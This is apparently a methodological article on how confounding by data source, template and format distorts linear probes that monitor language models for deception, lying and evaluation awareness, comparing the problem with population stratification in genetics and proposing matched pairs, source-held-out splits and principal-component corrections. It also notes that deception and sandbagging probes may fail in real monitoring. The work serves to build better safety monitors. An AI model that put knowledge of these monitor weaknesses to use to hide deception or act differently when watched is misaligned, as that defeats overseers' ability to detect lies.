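Those probes may be detecting irrelevance rather than deception. Many of the misleading answers don't address the question. For example, one answer to a question about what hippos eat describes what African predators hunt. A probe that had learned whether answers fit their questions would flag that answer even if it misled no one. Berger's test can't distinguish the two explanations because it has no answers that are irrelevant but not misleading.

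Smith and colleagues suggest using a falsehood detector against such evasions by asking the model follow-up questions and checking those answers too. If Bronston had been asked again about his personal accounts, he would have had to admit to them, refuse to answer or tell an outright lie. The method depends on a detector that still works on answers to "Did you lie?" In that setting, the probe on Gemma 4 fell from 1.000 to 0.171 when both answers shared a persona.

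## Building a dataset in which the concept and its companions separate

When a label always occurs with one source, no later analysis can separate the two, so researchers have to change the dataset itself. They can write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, include every combination of concept and confounder values, balance the labels within each source, add examples in which concept and confounder disagree, or have the probed model write the text. Each method has drawbacks and can leave an unrecorded confounder in place.

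### Matched pairs

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used matched pairs to train some of the early probes for evaluation awareness. They built their preferred probe for Llama-3.3-70B from about 200 questions, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and the probe was the average difference between the activations at the two answers.

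Subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels everything they share. In the worked example, if both members come from the same source, the difference is a·u plus noise, however large the source effect b is. If the paired texts are nearly identical, the subtraction also cancels most of the noise that varies from text to text, and a few pairs may be enough. By comparison, 16 unrelated examples per class, with independent noise in 5,120 dimensions, would give a direction whose cosine with u is only 0.04.

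The remaining difference is the effect of the edit, which may include more than the concept. Changing "Yes" to "No", for example, also changes whether the answer agrees with the question, whatever the question is about. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to "a real user" and the other that it is talking to "an AI evaluator". Their direction could reflect that choice of words, and Noël's cosine of 0.37 between directions from different wordings suggests that such effects are large. So the pairs need many wordings, which someone has to write. For truth, a perfect pair is impossible, because a false version of a true statement has to contain different words.

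Matching the training pairs also doesn't prevent confounding in the test data. Heidari and colleagues tested their direction on 100 prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real users' requests to ChatGPT. In all six models the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while several layers of the Olmo models were below chance. They acknowledge that the two collections differ in topic, style and length, but consider surface features an unlikely explanation because the training pairs were matched. Matching does more to keep surface features out of the direction than to keep them from affecting the test score. For example, a direction for "an AI evaluator" may overlap with formality, and it would then separate MASK from WildChat because of their difference in formality. Their control with random directions rules out luck but not this kind of overlap.

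### Crossing the concept with its confounders

Crossing a concept with a confounder means collecting examples of every combination of the two. For truth and negation, the four combinations are true and false statements with and without "not". If each combination has the same number of examples, the confounder cancels in a difference of means.

A binary label and k two-valued confounders give 2^(k+1) cells, so each added confounder doubles the number. Three confounders need 16 cells, and eight need 512, or 51,200 examples at 100 per cell. Confounders with more values increase the number faster. For example, two labels, six personas, four templates, three lengths and two generating models make 2 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 cells.

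Some of these cells can be left empty if the confounders' effects add, because balancing each confounder separately is then enough. With two confounders, four of the eight cells can provide this balance. The positives have exactly one confounder, and the negatives have both or neither.

Even when no single confounder predicts the label, a combination of them may, and the model may also represent that combination. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately built their compliance test this way. Neither the bracket in the answer nor the required bracket predicts truth on its own, but a mismatch between them does. The five earlier probes all scored below chance on this test.

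### Repairing lopsided data

Often the data already exist, but one source supplies too many of the positives. Suppose the worked example has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and source 1 supplies 900 of the positives and 100 of the negatives. A counterexample is a positive from source 0 or a negative from source 1. The table shows how three kinds of repair change the weight of the source direction v in a difference-of-means probe. The concept direction u has a weight of 1 in every case.

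| Repair | Examples per class | Weight on the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| Keep 100 examples from each source in each class | 200 | 0 |
| Reweight so that both sources count equally in each class | 1,000 (worth 360) | 0 |
| Add 100 counterexamples per class | 1,100 | 1.9 |
| Add 350 counterexamples per class | 1,350 | 1.0 |
| Add 800 counterexamples per class | 1,800 | 0 |

Discarding examples is the simplest repair, but it wastes the most data. Schuler and Schuler's matched set of mouse skulls kept only 16% of the scans. Reweighting keeps every example, but in a class of 1,000, the 100 rare examples carry half the weight. The variance of the class average is proportional to (1/900 + 1/100)/4 = 1/360, so the 1,000 examples are as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

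A few counterexamples barely change a difference of means. Logistic regression can respond more strongly, because the examples it gets wrong affect it most, but in thousands of dimensions it can also memorize a handful of exceptions. Von Klinski and colleagues made instruction-conflicting examples a third of their training data and included examples of both labels among them. If every counterexample came from a new template and had the same label, a probe could learn the template instead of the concept.

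A successful repair can look like a failure on held-out data with the original mix. In the worked example, the repair lowers the pooled AUROC from 0.91 to 0.76.

### Four cells for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is hard to separate from the features that accompany it because evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks and ordinary prompts from chat logs. Nguyen and colleagues compared their probe with two simple baselines on a mixed set of evaluation and deployment prompts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. But neither baseline captures the layout of an exam question, and the ordinary prompts that the probe misclassified as tests included list puzzles that resemble benchmark problems.

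In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this by combining each context (evaluation or deployment) with each format (benchmark or casual). The casual evaluation prompts are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning dataset. For the benchmark-style deployment prompts, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only benchmark questions and unedited ShareGPT requests, and another probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

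| Format and context | Source | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, evaluation | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual, evaluation | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual, deployment | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark, deployment | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A probe could have used length as a shortcut, because the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT request had 113. To prevent this, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT requests from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each set.

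DeepSeek-V3 filled in an answer in some of the rewrites. With these leaked answers present, the standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94% to 95% that way. The leaked answers had been hiding part of the format effect, perhaps because a question with its answer filled in looks less like an exam.

The standard probe relies on format. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the ShareGPT requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure, and the probe classified almost none of those as evaluation. So neither the tone nor DeepSeek's wording in general explains the 94.5%.

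Whether the 94.5% is an error is less clear. A request rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, and a model good at recognizing tests might well classify it as one. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain why. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. Stated reasons may not match what a model computes, but if a small model's concept of a test is mostly format, crossing format with the label removes the concept along with the confounder.

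### What the four-cell probe learned

The design cannot support Devbunova's conclusion that the probe trained on all four cells learned the underlying concept. Crossing broke the link between format and label, but the source still predicted the label perfectly because every evaluation prompt came from an academic dataset and every deployment prompt from ShareGPT. DeepSeek also rewrote prompts only on the deployment side, and the MuTual lines were shorter than the other prompts because the length matching covered only the two standard cells.

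The perfect score on MuTual adds to the doubt. Its prompts are opening lines cut off from the rest of the dialogue, so they contain little that suggests a test. The standard probe, which was not trained on MuTual, classified none of them as evaluation, while the four-cell probe, which was trained on it, classified all of them as evaluation. The four-cell probe would also get this score if it had learned to recognize MuTual's style.

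Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to open models and scored the models' own judgments. The best AUROC was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491. Nayan and colleagues nevertheless accept that the four-cell probe recovers a genuine signal. The models' answers don't refute that interpretation, because a model can fail to report something its activations contain. Still, the probe is nearly perfect on a distinction that the model itself gets right only by chance, which is what we would expect if the probe were detecting the source.

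Adding a cell of academic questions that real users ask in ordinary use, such as a student pasting in an exam question for help, would help show whether the four-cell probe follows context or source. A probe that follows context should classify most of these prompts as deployment, while one that follows source should classify them as evaluation. ShareGPT requests reused as test items, with a grading rubric attached, would provide the same check in the other direction. The new prompts would have to stay out of the probe's training data, and all the cells should go through the same rewriter so that its style cannot reveal the label.

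Noël's design already places the same task text in both contexts. Its drawback is that the prompt states the context, which a model would usually have to infer in practice.

### Splitting by source

Devbunova used a standard 80/20 split for the four-cell probe and mentioned no grouping by dataset or by original request. In a random split, each source appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe can raise its test score by recognizing sources. A ShareGPT request can also be in the training set while its rewrite, with the same content and label, is in the test set.

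*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) measured the effect of such a split on recordings of brain activity. Ten people each saw 72 images 72 times, and classifiers predicted from the recordings which of six kinds of object an image showed. At least 18 published papers had used classifiers trained and tested on recordings of the same images. Kilgallen and colleagues tested each classifier on both training images and new images, and estimated that the published accuracies were 4.46% to 7.42% too high. They then sorted the images into arbitrary categories, and the classifiers could predict these too, as long as the training and test recordings shared images.

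As a control, researchers can give each source a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe predicts these labels on held-out examples, the train-test split lets it score well by recognizing sources.

Splitting by source means holding out every example from one source, training on the rest, and repeating this for each source. A text and its rewrites stay on the same side of the split, as do both members of a matched pair. Each held-out source needs examples with both labels, because otherwise AUROC can't be computed within it. The effective sample size also shrinks, because five sources give only five scores, however many prompts each one contains.

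The method can expose a shortcut even with source-nested labels. In Devbunova's data, a researcher could train the probe on the other three cells and test whether it still classifies MuTual as evaluation. If it did not, the 100% result would have depended on seeing MuTual in training.

### When exact balance pushes a score below chance

A random split can also produce scores below chance, even in balanced data. Suppose a dataset has five true and five false statements on each topic, and the training set gets all five true statements about volcanoes but only three of the false ones. Both of the remaining volcano statements are then false. A probe that has learned only to recognize volcanoes will classify them as true, because most volcano statements in training were true, and get both wrong.

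The two test statements have the same label in 4 out of every 9 possible splits, and the topic probe is then always wrong. In the other 5, the training set contains four statements with each label, so the probe does no better than chance. Its expected accuracy is therefore 5/9 × 50% ≈ 28%. Matched pairs lower the accuracy further. When a random 80% of the texts go into training, a test item's partner is in the training set about 80% of the time. A probe that detects only the pair's topic then gives the item its partner's label, which is wrong, so its overall accuracy is about 10%.

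Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give a starker example from brain imaging. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two of the runs and B in the other two. If the measurement depends only on trial order, with 10 for the first trial in each run and 20 for the second, both conditions average 15, and an ordinary comparison of averages correctly finds no difference.

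If a run in which A came first is held out, B came first in two of the remaining three. A then averages 16.7 and B 13.3 in those three runs, so a classifier learns that higher values mean A. In the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the training set balanced as well, either by holding out whole topics or by holding out one true and one false statement from each topic. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the unchanged analysis on the suspected confounder alone. For a probe, this means replacing the activations with the topic labels, which should give 50% accuracy if the split is sound. A below-chance score on held-out examples from the training dataset needs this check before researchers interpret it as evidence of a reversed confounder. The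 split cannot cause below-chance accuracy on a separate dataset.

### Text the model did not write

On-policy text is the closest match to the text a monitor will process, but it's hard to collect when the behavior is rare. Researchers therefore often edit existing text or use another model's answers.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of data for hallucinations, which it defines as claims that the material in the prompt doesn't support. Its probes combine many layers and tokens, so they are more flexible than a single direction. The table shows F1 scores on hallucinations that Llama-2-13B produced itself.

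| Task | Trained on the model's own text | Trained on edited data | Best random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on edited data did no better than guessing on the restaurant descriptions and only slightly better on dialogue. This may be because of how the data was edited, rather than because the model did not write the text. For these two tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues mostly created hallucinations by altering the facts in the prompt, and left the prompts of faithful examples unchanged. A probe could therefore learn to detect altered prompts, which would explain why the same probes scored 0.95 and 0.99 on edited test data.

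In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for invented names, dates and citations in long answers. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B performed about as well after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as after training on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. These detectors also adjust the model's weights, so the result may not hold for purely linear probes. In their data, real and invented details occur side by side in the same answers, so knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't reveal the label, as it often can with edited data.

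Kirch and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation*, compared ways of generating training responses for eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy. The effect of the generation method varied by behavior. Changing the subject domain between training and test lowered probe performance more than changing the generation method did. When on-policy examples from the target domain are unavailable, they therefore recommend off-policy text from that domain over on-policy text from a different one.

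They also found that some off-policy probes still worked on test data in which the model had an incentive to show the behavior, and that these probes tended to work with on-policy data too. They therefore expect probes for deception and sandbagging to be among those that may fail in real monitoring. This is plausible, because a model can recognize an invented citation in another model's answer, but reading another model's lie may not put it in the same state as telling one.

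## The same problem in genetics and how its terms carry over

Geneticists encountered this kind of confounding long before language model probes existed, and they call it population stratification. It occurs when a sample mixes groups that differ in both the outcome and the measured features, which makes the features seem to predict the outcome.

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, searches the genome for places associated with a trait such as height or diabetes. Most of the genome is the same in everyone, but at millions of positions, called variants, people differ in a letter of DNA. The alternatives at a position are called alleles. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given allele. For each variant separately, researchers fit the regression

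Y = μ + βX + error

where Y is the trait, X is the number of copies of the allele, and β is the effect size, the average change in the trait per copy. They usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, because a million tests at the ordinary threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives by chance. The strict threshold protects against chance but not against confounding.

### The chopsticks gene

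In *Beware the chopsticks gene*, Hamer and Sirota (2000) explain the problem with an invented story. A researcher asks several hundred students how often they eat with chopsticks and tests their DNA. One variant accounts for nearly half of the variation in chopstick use, and the result holds up at a second university. Two years later, the variant turns out to be in an immune-system gene. Its alleles differ in frequency between people of Asian and European descent, who also differ in chopstick use for cultural reasons.

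The table shows how this happens, using made-up numbers for 500 chopstick users and 500 non-users. Population A supplies 90% of the users and 10% of the non-users, the same proportions as source 1 in the worked example. Allele G makes up 70% of the gene copies in population A and 30% in population B.

| | Copies of G among users | Copies of G among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Population A | 630 of 900 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
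| Population B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Both together | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

Within each population, G is equally common among users and non-users. In the pooled sample it is almost twice as common among users, with a p-value far below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A second university with the same mix of students would give the same result, just as held-out data from the same sources did for the confounded probe.

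The course notes *GWAS 6* (Pirinen, 2019) turn this into a definition. If β is zero in the regression Y = μ + γZ + βX but not when Z is left out, then Z is a confounder of the association between X and Y. In the table, Z is the population, and including it makes β exactly zero.

A standard real example is a 1988 study by Knowler and colleagues of the Gm haplotype, a group of alleles that people inherit together, and type 2 diabetes in Native Americans. According to *Population Stratification in the Context of Diverse Epidemiologic Surveys Sans Genome-Wide Data*, the people with and without diabetes had different proportions of Native American and European ancestry. Diabetes and the frequency of the haplotype both varied with ancestry, so the haplotype looked relevant to the disease.

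A study of HIV patients shows how large the effect can be. *Correcting for Population Stratification Reduces False Positive and False Negative Results* tested human variants against variation in the virus and found that one on chromosome 12 was associated with an amino acid in a viral enzyme at p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Correcting for human ancestry weakened this to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, and also correcting for the virus's ancestry weakened it to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is unremarkable among so many tests. The paper calls the association a false positive, probably correctly. But correction also weakens a true association if it follows ancestry, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the association is false.

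### Laboratory batches

The groups in a sample can also be batches processed by different laboratories. Pirinen describes a study in which one laboratory processes the patients' DNA in 2009 and another processes the healthy controls' in 2015. Any technical difference between the laboratories then looks like a genetic difference between patients and controls. Routine checks don't catch all such errors. In *A Simple and Fast Two-Locus Quality Control Test to Detect False Positives*, Lee, Nyholt and colleagues (2010) found a few hundred to several thousand faulty variants per dataset that had passed the standard checks.

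*Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* describes a study of gene activity that identified more than 4,000 genes that seemed to be more active in one of two ethnic groups than in the other. Akey and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that most of the European samples had been processed two years before the Asian ones. The year of measurement probably caused most of the differences.

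When examples are made with different prompts, the prompt is more like a laboratory batch than like ancestry. A system prompt or template is part of how the researcher produced the example, and it affects thousands of measurements. Geneticists would ideally assign samples to batches at random, but Pirinen notes that they rarely can, because most studies combine existing data. Probe researchers can usually assign templates at random, except when the prompt is what makes the model lie.

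### Small biases in height scores

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many variants:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_M x_M

Here x₁ to x_M are a person's allele counts, and the β values come from a GWAS. To compare populations, researchers use allele frequencies instead of individual counts.

Starting in 2012, several groups reported that northern Europeans have higher polygenic scores for height than southern Europeans. The difference seemed too large to come from random changes in allele frequencies, so they concluded that natural selection had favored tallness in the north. Most of them took their effect sizes from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies covering 253,288 participants in total.

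Two papers repeated the analysis with effect sizes from the UK Biobank, a single study with about 337,000 participants of British ancestry. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, tested whether populations differed more than expected by chance. When the test included many weakly associated variants, the p-value was 10⁻²²⁰ using GIANT's effect sizes and 5 × 10⁻⁷ using the UK Biobank's. When they estimated the effects from siblings in the UK Biobank, the signal disappeared. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, likewise found much weaker or no evidence for selection.

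This case is instructive because the two sources agreed closely on individual variants. Sohail and colleagues report a genetic correlation of 0.94 between them. Alleles more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have slightly higher effects in GIANT, but in Berg and colleagues' comparison this tendency explained only about 6% of the variance in the differences between the two sets of effect sizes.

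Even a small bias in each variant's effect can add up to a large false difference between north and south. Suppose that the true effects of M variants are random, with standard deviation σ and no relation to geography, and that each measured effect also includes a bias proportional to the variant's north–south frequency difference, with a standard deviation of 0.1σ. The biased effects still correlate at 0.995 with the true ones. But when north and south are compared, the true effects partly cancel, so their sum grows with √M, while the biases all point the same way, so their sum grows with M. The false difference is therefore 0.1 × √M times as large as the typical true one. With 1,700 variants, roughly the number in some of these scores, it is more than four times as large.

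The false result also looked plausible because northern Europeans really are taller. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, an article in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, explains how confounding produces this match. If one group is taller for environmental reasons, the study counts alleles that are more common in that group as "tall" ones, and the score then reproduces the existing height difference.

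### A probe as a polygenic score

A linear probe has the same form as a polygenic score. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all the coordinates of an activation (5,120 for Qwen3-14B). The difference-of-means probe also gets its weights in a similar way, one coordinate at a time.

A test of a single variant is more like asking whether one coordinate differs between lies and honest answers. Strong single associations can remain valid at a level of stratification that makes a score unreliable. Sohail and colleagues do not question the strongest individual associations in GIANT, only conclusions based on large numbers of weak ones. A probe also adds up many weak contributions, so small biases in its weights deserve more suspicion than their size suggests. For example, a probe direction with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to an unbiased one can still have a tenth of its length along a source direction.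 If a new template moves activations by 30 standard deviations along that source direction, it moves the probe's score by 3.

The comparison also suggests examining the sample before the fitting method. GIANT and the UK Biobank led to different conclusions mainly because they recruited different people. Von Klinski and colleagues likewise note that the eight published probes they tested are all linear and differ most in the composition of their training data.

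A score can show group differences even when it measures almost nothing. The Infinitesimal describes a score for ADHD from a study that had detected almost no genetic influence on the condition. The average score still differed between broad population groups, and one group's average was nearly a standard deviation from the overall average. When the weights were estimated within families, four of the five groups moved to the other side of that average. Stratification is one reason such comparisons fail, and another is that the measured variants are better proxies for the causal ones in some populations than in others. Still, the result resembles the version of the worked example in which the probe scored well even though there was no concept to detect.

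The correspondences are as follows.

| Genetics | Probing |
|---|---|
| Person | Example |
| Variant | Activation coordinate or feature |
| Trait | Label |
| Ancestry | Source |
| Laboratory batch | Template, system prompt or generating model |
| Effect size of a variant | Weight of a coordinate |
| Polygenic score | Linear probe |
| Relatedness between two people | Similarity between two examples |
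| Siblings | Matched pair |

### Siblings and matched pairs

Siblings make a good comparison because they share their ancestry and much of their environment, but differ in their alleles by chance, since each parent passes on one of two alleles at random. Comparing siblings would have removed the chopsticks association.

This protection requires more data. Hamer and Sirota calculate that researchers need to genotype 152 unrelated people or 432 siblings to have an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains 5% of the variation in a trait. A sibling study that finds nothing may be too small, so Hamer and Sirota accept stratification as the explanation only if the two designs give significantly different effect sizes. The same caution applies to matched pairs of texts. A probe that ranks 65% of pairs correctly in the long run will rank no more than 10 out of 20 pairs correctly about one time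 in eight.

A study of about 17,500 sibling pairs seemed to confirm the signs of selection on height, and researchers trusted it because the design should have been immune to stratification. But Berg and colleagues and Sohail and colleagues found that its effect sizes were correlated with ancestry. The researchers who produced the sibling data then traced the problem to a software bug, and the corrected data showed no consistent signal of selection. A probe built from matched pairs needs a similar check of whether its scores differ between sources among examples with the same label.

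Some researchers had picked variants from GIANT and then used siblings only to re-estimate their effects. Simulations in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores* (Zaidi and Mathieson, 2020) show that this reduces the bias but does not remove it. Variants that correlate with ancestry are more likely to be picked, and re-estimating their effects does not change which variants were picked. The equivalent mistake with a probe would be to choose the layer, token position or features on confounded data and then fit the weights on matched pairs.

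Veller and Coop show in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* that even a complete sibling design can attribute to one variant the effects of others on the same chromosome, because children inherit DNA in long stretches. The bias is usually small for one variant but can add up in a score that combines many. Unintended changes in matched texts cause a similar problem. It may be worse there, because inheritance is random, while a single author or model may make the same unintended changes in every pair.

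Better control can shrink an effect without removing it. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* measured how strongly signs of recent selection correlate with a variant's association with height. The correlation was 0.022 in the standard analysis and 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020) within families. Some selection for height may therefore be real, though the evidence is much weaker than it appeared before 2019.

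### The inflation factor and a possible substitute

Geneticists can also look for stratification without knowing which groups are in the sample. They assume that most variants have no effect on the trait, so most test statistics should look like chance results. The genomic inflation factor λ is the median observed chi-square statistic divided by 0.455, the median expected if no variant had an effect. A value well above 1 suggests that something is inflating the test statistics across the whole genome.

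Pirinen demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated people living along a line across Finland. Both the trait and the frequencies of 1,000 variants change along the line, but none of the variants affects the trait. The simulation gave λ = 5.28. Pirinen then gave one variant a real effect, which was hard to find among the false associations (λ = 4.95). Adding each person's location to the regression lowered λ to 1.07.

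λ can be close to 1 even when there is confounding. Zaidi and Mathieson show that an environmental effect confined to one small area distorts only a few variants, so the median hardly changes. A very large study of a trait with thousands of small genetic effects, however, will have a high λ even without confounding. A correction called genomic control divides every statistic by λ, which returns the median to its expected value. But it corrects all variants by the same factor, although some follow ancestry much more closely than others.

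Calculating λ over activation coordinates would not work well, because researchers have no reason to presume that most coordinates are unrelated to the concept. Suppose again that two sources differ by 0.05 standard deviations in every coordinate, and that one source supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. The classes then differ by 0.04 standard deviations in each coordinate, even if the model has no representation of the concept. If the coordinates are independent, λ would be about 2.1 for 1,000 examples per class and about 18 for 10,000. A concept that moved every coordinate by 0.04 standard deviations would produce the same values of λ.

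Hamer and Sirota describe a test by Pritchard and Rosenberg that uses 15 to 20 random variants unconnected to the gene of interest. If those variants also correlate with the trait, the sample is probably stratified. For a lie probe, properties of the texts could substitute for the variants. Researchers could list 100 properties that should have nothing to do with lying, such as whether the question mentions an animal or contains a number, and test each for association with the label. In well-mixed data, about five would have p-values below 0.05, and the median chi-square statistic would be near 0.455. Much higher numbers would mean that the lies and the honest answers differ in many unintended ways.

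Researchers would have to choose the list before seeing the results, as Hamer and Sirota require for the genetic version. The list also has to contain properties that vary between sources about as much as the real confounder does, or the test will be falsely reassuring. Like a text baseline, the test cannot show whether the probe uses any of these differences between sources.

### Where the comparison breaks

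Geneticists often have to rely on statistical correction because they can only study the people who exist. Probe researchers choose their data, so they should usually prefer collecting better examples to correcting for confounding statistically.

On the other hand, confounding is more often impossible to correct in probing data than in genetic data. Pirinen gives the example of a badly designed study that takes its heart patients from Helsinki and its healthy controls from Estonia. Adjusting for country leaves nothing to compare, because neither country supplies both groups. Geneticists regard this example as a caricature, but in probing it is common for each data source to supply only one label.

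Properties other than source can also be inseparable from the one a probe is meant to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes fitted only to contexts in which a model answers truthfully. In those contexts, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training data cannot separate the two. In the paper's game, such probes followed the true answer at middle layers and reversed at later ones. The paper recommends also training on deceptive contexts when labeled examples exist. It also found that probes trained to recognize deceptive instructions did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers.

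Activation coordinates also differ from variants because they are not units of inheritance. An allele is a physical thing that a child either receives or doesn't, and variants on different chromosomes are inherited independently. No similar process shuffles the coordinates of an activation. Rotating the whole activation space gives new coordinates with the same information. A linear probe works equally well in either set, but any count of "associated coordinates" changes.

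Genetic variants also differ from activation coordinates in what they can cause. A variant can influence a person's height, so researchers can use a GWAS to study the size of that influence. In a probing dataset, the text and its context produce the activation and the researcher assigns the label, so a coordinate does not cause an example to be a lie. Removing confounding from a probe therefore gives a better measure of what the activations encode, but it does not estimate their effects.

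The full genetic procedure adjusts for principal components or relatedness, checks for leftover inflation and confirms associations in siblings. No published work appears to have applied all of it to probes. In related work, *DEPART* (2026) fits a mixed model to the benchmark scores of seven language models in 54 languages, and *Harnessing population diversity* applies the lesson of the chopsticks gene to brain research. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) does the reverse, using methods for interpreting neural networks to find genetic associations. Adapting the genetic corrections to probes is therefore a proposal built from established parts, and how well they work together on activations is not yet known.

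## Correcting with principal components

A widely used correction in genetics infers people's ancestry from their genotypes, so it needs no ancestry records. In *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies* (2006), Price, Patterson and colleagues compute the principal components of a sample's genotypes, the directions in which the genotypes vary most. Ancestry affects variants all over the genome, so the leading components tend to correlate with it. In a European sample, one component might run from northwest to southeast, with each person j at a position a_j along it.

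The next step removes whatever this position predicts. If g_ij is the number of copies of an allele that person j has at variant i, the adjusted value is

g′_ij = g_ij − γ_i·a_j, where γ_i = Σ_j a_j·g_ij / Σ_j a_j²

Here γ_i is the slope from regressing the variant on the position. Price and colleagues adjust the trait in the same way, then test whether the adjusted variant and trait still correlate. This is equivalent to a regression with the positions as covariates.

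In simulated studies with 500 patients and 500 controls, one population supplied 60% of the patients and 40% of the controls. Some variants had no effect on the disease but were far more common in one population (80% versus 20%). Without correction, 85% of these variants were significantly associated with the disease. Genomic control lowered this to 50%, and principal components lowered it to 0.01%, the rate expected by chance. With principal components, the share of truly harmful variants detected fell only from 51% to 49%.

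In a harder simulation, half of the patients came from a population with no controls. Correcting with the components still prevented false positives, but the detection rate for harmful variants fell from 51% to 27%, the same as if those 250 patients had been left out of the study.

Price and colleagues also tried the method on 488 European Americans. The third component showed traces of how the laboratory had processed the samples. This is encouraging for probes, because the unrecorded differences in their data are more like laboratory batches than like ancestry.

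### The steps for a probe

A version for probes could go as follows.

1. Record the training activations at the layer and token position that the probe will use. Subtract from each activation the average of its own class: x̃_i = x_i − μ(y_i), where μ(y_i) is the average of all training examples with the same label.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these centered activations, C = (1/n) Σ x̃_i x̃_iᵀ. Take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix P.
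3. Project the components out of every activation, in the training and test data alike: x′ = x − PPᵀx.
4. Fit the probe on the x′ of the training examples.
5. Compute the AUROC within each source, and then average over the sources.

The genetic method does not include class centering, a step that the worked example below justifies. Correcting a new text requires neither a label nor a source tag, because P is already fixed. But P contains only directions along which the training data varied, so the correction may not remove the effect of a new template.

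Steps 1 and 2 should use only the training examples. In high dimensions, a leading component partly fits the noise in the examples used to compute it. If those include the test examples, projecting out the component also removes some of the test examples' noise and makes the probe look better than it is.

The number of components removed, k, matters more for probes than in genetics. Price and colleagues use ten by default, and their simulated results were almost identical with one, two, five or ten. Each variant is a tiny part of the genome, so removing a few unnecessary components hardly affects it. But a probe's concept may be one of the leading components. A safer rule is to compute two AUROCs for each component, one for the source among examples with the same label and one for the label within each source, and to remove the components that score high on the first and near 0.5 on the second.

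If nobody recorded the sources, researchers can read the texts with the highest and lowest scores on each component. Geneticists similarly check which variants contribute to a component. *A Genome-Wide Investigation of SNPs and CNVs in Schizophrenia* found that several leading components reflected stretches of reversed DNA rather than ancestry, and kept four for the correction. It's also worth checking that a component found in one half of the data reappears in the other. *Does standard adjustment for genomic population structure capture direct genetic effects?* (Sotoudeh, Trejo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of white British people in which components after the seventh did not replicate.

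Using the components as covariates works in a GWAS but not in a linear probe. A component's score is a weighted sum of coordinates that the probe already has, so adding it as an input doesn't stop the probe from using the source. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) argues more generally that covariates in a classifier of brain scans can't isolate one predictor's contribution to accuracy, because confounders also improve the predictions. A GWAS avoids this problem because it reports the predictor's coefficient, which covariates can isolate.

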